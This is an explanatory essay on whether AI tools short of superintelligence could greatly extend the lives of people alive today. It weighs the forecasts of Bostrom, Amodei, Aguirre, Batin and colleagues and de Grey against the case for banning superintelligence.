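# Could AI tools, without superintelligence, greatly extend the lives of people alive today?

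## The question and why the answer matters

Life extension here means lengthening human life by treating aging itself, rather than preventing early deaths one cause at a time. Researchers have not yet shown that any treatment slows aging in people. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect machines far more capable than any human scientist to change that, perhaps quickly. Others expect the same machines to kill everyone and want governments to ban them. If aging can't be stopped without such machines, a permanent ban would leave everyone alive today to die at about the usual age.

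Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. That figure includes deaths from "disease, aging, and other tragedies", so a cure for aging would not prevent all of them. It would still prevent a great many, since most people die of age-related and other medical conditions.

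How much a ban would harm these people depends on what medicine could do without superintelligence. If biologists with good but limited AI tools could find the same treatments, a ban that left those tools legal would delay the treatments by some years, or possibly not at all. The harm would also be smaller if no AI could deliver the treatments before today's adults died, because they would then miss the treatments with or without a ban. Bostrom, who endorses no particular policy, accepts that effective anti-aging therapy from some other source would make it reasonable to wait longer for superintelligence, perhaps much longer.

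### Whose interests count

The argument is strongest on what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects people who exist or will exist whatever we do. On an impersonal view, effects on people whose existence depends on what we do now also matter.

The difference matters a great deal for AI. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, worked out what each view implies about the pace of technology. Someone who adds up the welfare of all possible future people should care about safety almost to the exclusion of speed. By his reckoning, cutting the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone with a person-affecting view cannot reason that way, because nobody now alive would live to see the end of the delay. They also cannot appeal to the interests of later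 generations in general, because large choices about technology change who meets whom and when they conceive, so a world with a ban and a world without one would soon contain different children. On this view, neither set of children gives us a reason to prefer one world to the other.

Extinction remains very bad on a person-affecting view, since it would kill everyone alive. But Bostrom observed that if people can only expect ordinary lifespans, extinction would cut each life short by an average of perhaps 40 years, which puts it "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. The chance of a vastly longer life gives each person more to lose, both from a catastrophe and from dying of old age just before the treatments arrive. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh these two risks against each other.

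Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions two ways living people might come to enjoy such lives. One is a technological "singularity", meaning sudden, runaway technical progress. The other is a breakthrough in life extension, possibly through nanotechnology that could control the body's chemistry. So even in this early paper, superintelligence was not the only hope for stopping aging.

### The kinds of AI in dispute

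Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Journalists tend to define it more loosely. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), for example, describes it as "vastly more capable than humans". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. Usage varies. Dario Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead in *Machines of Loving Grace*, while Bostrom does not separate AGI sharply from superintelligence because his argument does not depend on the exact boundary.

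The argument about tools depends on whether a ban on superintelligence would permit running a million copies of a system no better than a good human biologist. Those copies might be exactly what a large program of aging research needs, so permitting them would make a real difference to what medicine could achieve under the ban.

Tool AI is AI built for bounded tasks under human direction. The definition comes from Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he distinguishes three properties of AI systems: autonomy, generality and intelligence. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is extremely capable at one thing. Systems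 with two of the properties are more useful and harder to manage. Aguirre would allow these with care, but forbid systems that combine all three to a high degree. This would still allow much powerful software, including several limited systems working together under human supervision and direction. People would have to keep the important decisions, and any autonomous part would need guaranteed limits on what it could do.

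A ban here means a permanent, enforced prohibition on building superintelligence that leaves tool AI legal. Actual proposals are often less absolute. The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, for instance, would allow the prohibition to end once there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. But Bostrom worries that a pause presented as brief could become permanent without anyone formally deciding that it should. The distinction may matter little to an eighty-year-old, who would probably not outlive even a thirty-year prohibition.

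### What aging is

Aging is the gradual loss of the body's ability to keep itself in working order. Damage builds up, and the systems that normally contain it or recover from it work less well.

Copying errors, radiation and the by-products of ordinary metabolism constantly damage DNA. Cells have several repair systems, but none is perfect, so mutations accumulate with age in many tissues. The body's response to the damage can also cause harm. A cell that detects broken DNA may stop dividing, kill itself or send out inflammatory signals. This helps to prevent cancer, but signaling that persists for years can injure the surrounding tissue. *The Hallmarks of Aging* (Chmielewski and Strzelec, 2026) describes this as a tension between short-term protection and late-life harm, and it's one reason why aging is hard to treat. Telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, pose a similar problem.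 They shorten as cells divide, and when they become too short the tissue is less able to renew itself. Yet short telomeres also restrain early tumors, so a drug that lengthened them might help a cancer grow.

Biologists now commonly sort these processes into twelve "hallmarks" of aging. Besides DNA damage and telomere loss, the list includes misfolded proteins, failing mitochondria (the structures that supply cells with energy), stem cell exhaustion and chronic inflammation. The hallmarks overlap and contribute to one another. Animal experiments support a causal role for several of them, but Chmielewski and Strzelec stress that nobody has settled which ones come first, or which are necessary or sufficient for aging in humans. Aging also proceeds differently across organs and people, so a drug aimed at a single pathway is unlikely to work equally well for everyone.

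These changes matter for life expectancy mainly because they raise the risk of many diseases together. Age is the strongest common risk factor for cardiovascular disease, type 2 diabetes, cancer and neurodegenerative disorders such as Alzheimer's. This is the basis for the geroscience hypothesis, which holds that treating the shared processes of aging could delay many of these diseases at once. Chmielewski and Strzelec consider such broad benefits plausible in older adults, but they judge that the evidence so far supports narrower effects on particular diseases and bodily functions.

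Curing single diseases is a different aim from treating aging itself. If doctors completely cured an 80-year-old woman's heart disease, she would still have an 80-year-old's risk of cancer, stroke, dementia and pneumonia, and one of these would probably kill her before many years had passed. An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, so even a medicine that halved the risk at every age would add only about eight years of life. Discussions of what AI might do for medicine often fail to distinguish the two aims. Bostrom, for example, lists the regrowth of neurons lost to Alzheimer's and cancer drugs without side effects in the same passage as the restoration of full youthful vigor. The first two would be great advances, but people would still age.

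### Slowing, reversing and the size of the gain

Treatments aimed at aging itself could slow it or reverse it. Slowing aging means reducing the rate at which the risk of death rises with age. Reversing aging, or rejuvenation, means returning an old body to the risk of death of a younger one. A 25-year-old might benefit about equally from either, at least for some decades. An 80-year-old would benefit much less from slowing aging than from reversing it, because slowing delays further damage but leaves existing damage in place. Slowing aging is therefore probably not enough to save people who are already old.

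Reversal is also easy to claim too early. Several laboratory measures of "biological age" move up and down after pregnancy, surgery, infection or exercise, and Chmielewski and Strzelec caution that reversing a biomarker is not the same as reversing the aging of the whole organism. The test of a treatment is whether the people who receive it live longer, and stay well for longer, than they otherwise would have.

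"Radical life extension" can mean anything from a healthy century to something close to immortality, so it helps to fix some sizes:

- A modest gain is up to about 10 extra years.
- A large gain is about 20 to 50 extra years.
- An open-ended gain holds a person's risk of death near that of a young adult indefinitely.

Radical life extension here means a large or open-ended gain for typical adults rather than a lucky or wealthy few. Even with an open-ended gain, people would still die, because young adults die too, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom calculates that someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old could expect to live for about 1,400 years.

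The size of the gain affects the case against a ban as much as its likelihood does. Bostrom's main calculations assume the open-ended gain, but he also considers a gain of only 20 years, which he suggests might describe a world where the underlying processes of aging remain untreated. A person could reasonably accept a serious risk of death to gain many centuries of life but refuse the same risk to gain 20 years. Anyone who says that AI tools would also extend life therefore needs to say by how much. A modest gain from these tools would not replace an open-ended one, although it might keep some people alive until something better became available.

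### Three questions and three positions

People who argue about AI and aging tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether a treatment that greatly extends life is possible, whether it can be developed without superintelligence, and whether it can arrive in time for people alive today.

There is some reason to think that greatly extending human life is possible. Species age at very different rates, and *The emerging role of miRNAs in biological aging and age-related diseases* cites the naked mole rat and the hydra, a small freshwater animal, as unusually long-lived species in which age-related disorders come late. Living things therefore don't have to age at the pace humans do. But this doesn't show that anyone can change that pace in an adult human, still less in an old one, and a treatment that is possible in principle could still take two centuries to find.

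Whether AI tools could find the treatments is also a separate question from whether the treatments would arrive in time. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would bring death rates down quickly, because new medicines must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. These delays don't show that such systems couldn't find the treatments, and they would apply equally to a drug designed by a superintelligence, unless it could also make the trials and distribution much faster. Aguirre's argument in Keep The Future Human also has a gap about timing. He argues that humanity can wait until it can build superintelligence safely, and that "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards." That could well be true if "everyone" includes future generations, but on a person-affecting view it is true only if the wait is short compared with the lives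 of the people waiting.

The main positions in the dispute are these:

- Only superintelligence would come in time: human researchers, even with excellent AI tools, would need longer to defeat aging than most living people have left, whereas superintelligence could do it soon enough to save many of them.
- AI tools would be enough: scientists with purpose-built AI could produce much the same medicine within the lifetimes of many people now alive, so a ban on superintelligence would cost them a delay and not their lives.
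- No AI could do it quickly: the main obstacles are missing data, slow experiments, long trials and the complexity of the body, and greater intelligence would not remove them before most people now alive had died.

Bostrom's view is closest to the first of these, though he allows that tools might produce a breakthrough if AGI is several decades away. The third draws on scientists who admire the new tools but doubt the more optimistic forecasts. Mindplex's *Solving Aging* discusses whether a shortage of data will hold AI back in medicine, and cites David Baker, who shared a Nobel Prize with Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, as a voice of caution.

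In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre defends AI tools but acknowledges that without AGI "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases". He considers this a real drawback, but accepts it because he thinks medical advances would be of little use in a world where unstable AI had led to war or social collapse. How much the delay matters depends on its length. If treatments arrived ten years later, most of today's 30-year-olds would still be alive to benefit, but a great many people now in their eighties would not. If they arrived sixty years later, most of the 30-year-olds would have died too.

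## The case that only superintelligence would come in time

A permanent ban on superintelligence would lead to the deaths of today's 30-year-olds, rather than just a longer wait for treatment, only if scientists with the permitted tools needed more than about half a century to bring aging under control. People who expect it to take that long usually argue that only a huge increase in the supply of intelligence is likely to speed up the science enough, not that human science must fail.

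### What Bostrom expects

Bostrom expects superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and therapies that would make old and sick people's bodies young again. He imagines doctors restoring worn joints and clogged arteries to their youthful condition, and he thinks such treatments would become "realistic and imminent" once superintelligence was guiding research. He considers the open-ended gain in lifespan that his main calculations assume to be cautious, because superintelligence could also reduce deaths from infections, accidents and suicide, and because he leaves out more exotic possibilities such as copying a person's mind into a computer.

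Bostrom says little about the biology of rejuvenation. In a footnote, he refers readers to earlier work on nanomedicine, one of his own books, and Amodei's essay.

He thinks weaker systems would disappoint, partly because trials and distribution would delay any new medicine. He also worries that AI just short of AGI might help someone make new bioweapons, or raise the stakes between rival powers until they went to war. If death rates changed sharply around that time, he thinks they would be more likely to rise than fall.

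Bostrom makes this argument while asking how long developers should pause once they have AGI but have not yet released it. His models often recommend pauses of months or a few years, and clinical trials could easily take longer than that. A permanent ban would give researchers thirty or fifty years with whatever AI remained legal, so slow trials would be a much smaller obstacle. Bostrom's doubts about near-AGI systems therefore don't tell us much about what medicine could achieve under a ban.

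He also says it might make sense to hold AGI back for 50 years if people became confident that, even without it, the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Most people could then expect to survive the wait, because by his reckoning their risk of dying during it would be no greater than the risk they now face in less than ten years. He seems to be adding five years at the present risk to 45 years at a tenth of it, which comes to 9.5 years of present risk. That calculation works if the treatment cuts the yearly risk of death to a tenth. If it only slowed further decline, an 80-year-old would keep at least an 80-year-old's risk throughout, and would almost certainly die before the 50 years were up.

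### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has worked in biology and neuroscience, gives a much fuller account of how AI could speed up medicine. He has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and he admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. His 2024 essay estimates how much time powerful AI could save, but it isn't about a ban and doesn't claim that narrower tools would fail.

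Amodei begins with the limits of intelligence. More pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes, and he thinks we should similarly ask how much a given task would benefit from more intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Sometimes the data don't exist. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but can't choose between them without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits also slow progress. Amodei therefore rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, but he thinks that intelligence makes it possible to get around many of these limits over time. Researchers might, for instance, invent a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

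Biology faces several of these limits at once. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and studies in people years or even decades. The data are plentiful but often poor. Amodei recalls that when he measured proteins, he couldn't tell which cells they were in, or which part of the cell. Many biologists have concluded that AI can analyze their data but can't improve it. Amodei replies that he has a different kind of AI in mind, a "virtual biologist" that would choose experiments, carry them out through robots or human assistants, and invent new ways to take measurements.

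Amodei guesses that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. These discoveries are often techniques for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He notes that the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes in general. The successful projects were often small, and few people believed in them. And since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another,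 many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

Ten times the usual rate for the first five to ten years after powerful AI exists gives 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in that period, but he very much doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because experimenting and developing new equipment take some minimum number of rounds.

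The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says, and his historical evidence for it is suggestive at best. Hindsight makes a connection that researchers missed look easier than it was. A list of small projects that succeeded also leaves out the many that failed, so it can't show how often ingenuity succeeds. Researchers would presumably make the easier discoveries first, so the pace might slow well before they had made a century's worth.

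### From faster biology to longer lives

Amodei writes that the compressed century might bring, among other things, the defeat of nearly all infectious disease and most cancer, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He points out that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. A lifespan of 150 might be enough to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy each year. Most people now alive could then live as long as they wanted, though Amodei says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

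This is the weakest step in the essay. The 20th-century gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone can slow aging in adults. Amodei concedes that the treatments would have to be different. He relies on the trend anyway, arguing that smooth trends in complicated things usually have a mixture of causes.

Amodei's argument about clinical trials also fits aging less well than other conditions. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need very large studies to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Trials can detect a large effect sooner. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. With powerful AI, he expects delays of about a year per drug,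 with many drugs in testing at once.

But researchers can count infections within months in a vaccine trial, whereas a drug that slows aging in healthy 50-year-olds might take many years to show any effect on deaths. Amodei suggests that the most important thing missing may be a reliable measure of biological aging, which would let researchers test treatments quickly. He accepts that scientists might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years without yet knowing it. A treatment that made old people measurably stronger and healthier would be easier to test than one that only slowed their decline.

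Amodei's forecast also implies that without powerful AI, the same progress would take human biologists 50 to 100 years. That would be too late for most adults now alive, as the case against a ban requires. But if legal AI tools merely doubled the speed of research, it would take 25 to 50 years, and many of today's young adults would live to see it. So anyone who accepts Amodei's figures but thinks only superintelligence would come in time has to believe that tools would speed up research very little.

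### Getting past trials and factories

In *The costs of caution*, an essay on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra and Piper base a similar hope on the number of researchers AI could add. They are responding to a man who objected, on behalf of people with terminal illnesses, to calls for an AI moratorium. They suggest that once AI can do all the work of a human scientist, the world could go from tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers to hundreds of millions of better ones. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then expect a good chance of one within years. Cotra and Piper mention grandparents in their nineties for whom faster AI might be the best hope of living more than a few years longer, but they still favor slowing down because of the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe.

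One reader of the essay objected that more researchers wouldn't remove the main bottlenecks, because scientists came up with a COVID vaccine very quickly and most of the delay came from human trials, manufacturing and distribution. Another reader replied that if AGI arrives in 2035 and discovers a cancer cure that humans would have found in 2200, patients would get it in 2040 even if trials and production take five years. That is 160 years before humans would have found it.

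The same reader thought AGI could shorten the delays too. It might find ways to test drugs reliably enough that regulators would relax the requirement for human trials, or that patients would buy the drugs in countries that allowed it. AGI equivalent to 100 million highly competent remote workers could plan the best use of every factory and delivery route, train new workers and instruct them in real time. It might also design robots to do the physical work.

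The point about dates shows that slow trials alone wouldn't cancel the benefit of a very large scientific advance. But the size of the benefit depends on how long humans would otherwise have taken. If they would have found the cure in 2060, AGI brings it forward by only 20 years. The hope of replacing human trials is more doubtful, because an AI would probably need a lot of good data about people to predict what a drug will do in them, and Amodei says biology lacks such data.

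### Whether a ban would cover this kind of AI

Amodei's forecast counts against a ban only if the ban would forbid the AI he describes, which it almost certainly would. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a time, and can do anything a person can do through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would be highly autonomous, general and intelligent, which is the combination Aguirre would prohibit. It clearly wouldn't be tool AI, though someone might argue that it fell slightly short of superintelligence.

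It is harder to say how much of the speed-up would disappear with it. Amodei bases the tenfold figure on what a much larger number of talented researchers could achieve, and he doesn't show that a single system must have every ability in his definition. Human scientists working with several more limited systems might get part of the benefit. But he also expects general AI to help design better specialized tools, such as successors to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If he is right, a ban would also hold back some tools it left legal.

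An online commenter who claimed to be an aging researcher replied to someone who thought systems like AlphaFold would be enough. The commenter wrote that without AGI, the chance of anyone now alive reaching 200 rounds to 0%, but added that strong superintelligence might not be necessary. They gave no reasons for the estimate, and we can't check their credentials, so it shouldn't carry much weight. Living to 200 is also far harder than gaining 20 or even 50 years.

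Another participant guessed the reasoning was that, without general AI, scientists wouldn't know which questions to ask or which specialized systems to build. The defender of tools answered that an AGI no smarter than a human wouldn't be much better at finding the right questions. This is plausible for one such system but less so for a million of them working much faster than people, and Amodei's argument relies on numbers and speed as well as intelligence.

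### Amodei's later forecasts

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeats his definition of powerful AI and says that it could be one or two years away. He still thinks that a century of scientific and economic progress will probably fit into a decade. He is more guarded about aging, writing only that it is "possible that we will greatly increase the human lifespan", and he lists this among the rapid changes that people would have to handle with care. He also calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped. This is a reason to doubt that a ban would work, but it doesn't address what would be lost if one did.

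The promised acceleration has not yet appeared. Piper (2026), in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, asked in March where all the scientific progress was. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that Amodei told the health news site STAT in July that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He cited the limits of current systems, of researchers' ability to use them, and of the infrastructure around science. His forecast starts only when powerful AI arrives, so we can't yet test it.

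He has nevertheless kept making it. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that he repeated the tenfold figure on X and expected early signs of progress from Anthropic's work in biology within months. He also mentioned that his father died of hepatitis C only a few years before drugs arrived that cure about 95% of patients. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* described a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, in which he said that within ten years AI could make four diseases no longer major unsolved challenges for medicine. This forecast concerns diseases rather than aging.

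### The estimate missing from Bostrom's paper

Bostrom doesn't say how likely effective anti-aging therapy is to come from a source other than AGI. The commenter DaystarEld thought this was a serious omission in a paper about the interests of everyone now alive. An 80-year-old might accept an enormous risk for a chance of rejuvenation. For people of 30 or 40, whether to do so depends on whether biotechnology could keep them alive until better treatments came along, and DaystarEld wanted that chance calculated.

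Another commenter pointed out that the paper does model a fall in death rates before AGI. DaystarEld replied that working out the consequences of such a fall is different from estimating how likely it is over the next 20 to 40 years. Bostrom divides progress in AI safety into several phases, each with its own speed, and tests many scenarios, but he gives much less attention to life extension without superintelligence. DaystarEld concluded that Bostrom's main results, many of which favor launching AGI as soon as possible, assume that the chance of such life extension is close to zero.

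Those results do assume that death rates stay constant until AGI arrives. But the missing probability may matter less to Bostrom's advice about short pauses than DaystarEld supposed. When Bostrom let death rates fall before AGI to the level he expects after it, the best pauses grew longer, but usually not dramatically, partly because most of the safety gains in his model come near the start of a pause. The probability matters much more to the case against a permanent ban.

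Bostrom apologized for having "nothing numerical" to offer, but agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer AI timelines better for existing people. So would progress in cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing cryonic methods work, but hardly anyone signs up for them. More people would want longevity treatments, although expensive ones might not reach enough people to change overall death rates much. He also said that technical progress on longevity has been slow so far, and that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill many of the people waiting for treatments.

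Bostrom saw some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up longevity research, and he took this as a further reason for any pause to come as late as possible. By the same reasoning, a ban that stopped development just below superintelligence would leave medical researchers with far better tools than one that stopped it today. But the systems just below superintelligence are also the ones he fears could make the world more dangerous, so a government might not want to leave them in general use for decades.

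## The case that AI tools would be enough

Defenders of AI tools only have to show that tools would bring aging under control before most people now alive had died, not that they would do it as fast as superintelligence. In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence.

The case has a reasonable starting point, because many tasks in aging research are narrow. A chemist wants to know which molecules will bind to a protein, and a doctor running a trial wants to know which blood measurements predict death. A program can learn to answer either question without being able to run a company or plan a war. Human scientists would do the work that calls for general intelligence, such as choosing problems and making sense of surprising results. One commenter on the essay by Cotra and Piper would rather slow all AI progress than none of it, but thought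 we can "almost have the best of both worlds" by slowing it selectively.

AlphaFold, which predicts how a chain of amino acids folds, is the usual example of what such tools can do. Mindplex describes the hope it has raised that a larger model could perhaps predict how molecules interact, and eventually how living cells respond to a treatment. Researchers could then try thousands of treatments on a computer for each one they tried in an animal. But protein folding was unusually well suited to AI, because biologists had been collecting protein structures in a public database since 1971, and each structure gave the program a correct answer to learn from. Nobody has a similar database of treatments that make old people younger, because no such treatments exist yet.

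### What Aguirre claims for medicine

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that AI tools can "revolutionize medicine" and speed up scientific discovery, mostly by supporting human experts. He says AI doesn't need to be a nuclear physicist because we already have nuclear physicists, and that biologists, chemists and medical researchers likewise want powerful tools and would use them very well. He sees no need for a server farm full of a million digital geniuses, which is close to what Amodei hopes for, because AI could help the millions of talented people the world already has.

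The chapter on tools in Keep The Future Human also gives some technical reasons to think that limits on AI wouldn't slow medicine much. DeepMind trained AlphaFold with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 large language model, so a cap aimed at the largest general systems wouldn't affect a program like it. A developer with a fixed budget could also spend half on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks. Aguirre expects this to produce superhuman ability at those tasks, backed by near-human general intelligence. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained anything bigger. But Webb was talking about the economy, which could grow that way without any progress against aging.

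Very little of Aguirre's case concerns aging. His executive summary mentions the reversal of aging only in a list of grand visions for superintelligence. He replies to the whole list at once, saying that people can create the beneficial technologies with AI tools and without AGI. He concedes that immortality would take longer, but he doesn't say how much longer or name a treatment.

His 2026 essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, is about steering companies away from building AI to replace people. He discussed it that May on a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. The episode covers competition for attention, automation, legal liability and international cooperation, but none of its chapters is about medicine.

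Aguirre can leave the question of aging open partly because he wants people to wait for safe superintelligence, so medical progress would depend on AI tools only until then. But anyone who died before then would have had only the medicine those tools made possible.

### Small gains that carry people to larger ones

*Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (2017), by Batin, Turchin and colleagues, gives a more detailed account of what AI could do about aging. They discuss "narrow AI", meaning programs that outperform people at a specific task, and consider three uses especially promising: finding combinations of drugs, finding measures of aging, and fitting treatment to the individual.

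Geroprotectors are drugs that slow aging in laboratory animals. Most of those that work in mice lengthen life by only 10 to 15%, and Batin and colleagues guess that the gain in humans might be nearer 5%. A few mouse studies suggest that the effects of different drugs can multiply, which is a good reason to combine them, but there are too many combinations to test. Because each drug can be either included or left out, ten drugs give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million, even at a single dose of each. Batin and colleagues point out that a campaign to fund a test of just one combination in mice had failed.

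They compare the search for drug combinations with Go, which has far too many possible moves to examine them all, so a neural network learns which ones to examine closely. A network trained on the properties and effects of known chemicals might similarly pick out a few promising drug combinations.

If this worked perfectly, the gains could be large. For someone who would otherwise die at 80, one drug with a 5% effect would add four years. Three such drugs whose effects multiplied would extend that person's life to about 93, and ten would extend it to about 130. That is the most favorable case, though. The paper itself warns that some geroprotectors are incompatible and that combining drugs can greatly reduce their effects. Two drugs that act on the same process may do little more together than either does alone.

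The comparison with Go also makes the search look easier than it is. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and record the result of each one. A program searching for drug combinations would get far less feedback, because a laboratory mouse takes two or three years to die of old age and a person takes much longer.

This is why Batin and colleagues, like Amodei, want a quicker way to measure aging. They hope to use biomarkers, measurements that predict how long an organism has left to live. They want biomarkers with a causal connection to death, which rules out gray hair, since dyeing it doesn't help anyone live longer. A good biomarker should also improve if aging is reversed. They suggest giving AI large collections of medical data, such as the records and blood samples that half a million older Britons have donated to a research biobank, and having it find groups of measurements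 that change together as people age. Doctors could later combine these measurements with a patient's genome and data from wearable devices to plan personal treatment.

The 2017 paper identified only one attempt to find biomarkers of aging with AI, which used neural networks trained on blood tests. Researchers have since taken up much of the program it proposed. Wilczok (2025) reviews the use of deep learning and generative AI to discover biomarkers, build aging clocks and identify geroprotectors. So the proposed tasks were sensible, although a large research effort doesn't guarantee longer lives. Such efforts can also go badly. The 2017 paper described IBM's Watson Health and the online doctor service Babylon as promising examples, but IBM sold Watson Health's main assets in 2022, and Babylon collapsed in 2023. The paper did warn that most startups in the field would fail.

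Batin and colleagues write that narrow AI will lead to dramatically slower aging, but in the near term they expect it to add only several years of life. They think those years could matter a great deal, because people who lived a little longer might still be alive when the next treatment arrived, and so on until medicine reached longevity escape velocity. In their view, if AGI comes by about 2037, most people alive could use it to extend their lives almost indefinitely, and it would make the slow work on geroprotectors obsolete. If AGI comes only toward the end of the century, they think most of these people will benefit only if a huge effort goes into every treatment available before then.

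In both cases, people survive by living until AGI arrives. Batin and colleagues therefore offer less support for a permanent ban than their confidence in narrow AI might suggest. They don't explain how scientists could build on the small gains to make larger ones with tools alone, as a ban would require. They do suggest that the exponential growth of AI, which they thought was doubling every year, could make up for a risk of death that doubles about every seven years. But making a program twice as good at a task such as recognizing speech doesn't halve anyone's risk of dying. Batin and colleagues also accept that narrow AI could take decades to move from the laboratory into ordinary medical practice.

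### Knowing which systems to build

Batin and colleagues help answer the objection that scientists wouldn't know which specialized systems to build without general AI, because they listed useful ones in 2017, when AI was far weaker than it is now. Aguirre's proposal would also permit what he calls passive "oracles", which can answer questions on any subject but don't act on their own. A biologist could ask an oracle which systems were worth building and then decide whether to follow its advice.

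The objection is still serious for aging, because scientists don't yet agree on which of the hallmarks drive the rest. AlphaFold's developers could work on a problem that biologists had defined decades earlier. But scientists took 25 years to recognize the value of CRISPR, and a tool built for some other purpose wouldn't necessarily have revealed it. If defeating aging mostly requires discoveries like CRISPR, scientists could spend a long time working on the wrong problems, even with specialized tools. An oracle might prevent this, but the better it became at choosing research problems, the harder it would be to call it a limited tool.

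### Smarter people and more money

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a much stricter ban than Aguirre does, suggest making people more intelligent, mainly because smarter researchers might learn how to build superintelligence safely. Such people could also work on aging. Amodei thinks the same few scientists tend to make the major discoveries. If he is right, even a small number of exceptionally able people could make a big difference.

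This plan would probably take decades. The most discussed methods involve selecting or editing embryos, and the children would have to grow up and train as scientists. If doctors could do this safely by 2030, which is very optimistic, the first of these researchers would start work in about 2055. By then, today's 30-year-olds would be almost 60 and most of today's 60-year-olds would be dead. The researchers would still need time to find a treatment. A method that worked in adults would be much quicker, but nobody has shown how to raise an adult's intelligence by anywhere near as much as the plan requires.

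Some opponents of superintelligence would instead redirect money and computers to longevity research. They point out that AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that the same sum would increase its funding at least a hundredfold. That might well do more against aging than anything else discussed here. But a ban on superintelligence wouldn't redirect the money. Investors fund AI because they expect to profit from it, and if governments prohibited the most ambitious projects, most of the money would presumably go to other software or leave AI altogether.

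Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) more modestly proposes that the leading AI companies commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public, and that the American government's Genesis Mission aim to cure cancer before the end of President Trump's term. Companies have already committed $2.4 billion in computing to the mission. The article calls the deadline very doable, although trials of a single new cancer drug can easily take longer than that. It also predicts that the cures will come from systems it describes as superintelligence, so it gives little support to the view that weaker tools would be enough.

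### What the forecasters assume

Several well-known people have predicted when aging or disease will be defeated. Most of their forecasts depend on AGI, so they don't support the case that AI tools would be enough.

Aubrey de Grey, who named longevity escape velocity, is the main exception. He thinks of aging as accumulated damage that doctors could repair piece by piece with stem cells, gene therapy and similar treatments, and his forecasts assume that human scientists will develop them. In 2004 he wrote for the BBC that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. The following year he estimated that, with adequate funding, researchers could within about ten years take two-year-old mice that would normally die at three and keep them alive until five. He gave even odds of comparable results in people within another 15 years, or by around 2030. By 2025, no laboratory had reported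 such mice. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036.

De Grey can fairly say that his forecasts haven't had a proper test, because the adequate funding never came. But a forecaster also has to predict funding, because someone who wants to know whether they will live to see a treatment needs to know what scientists are likely to do with the money they actually get.

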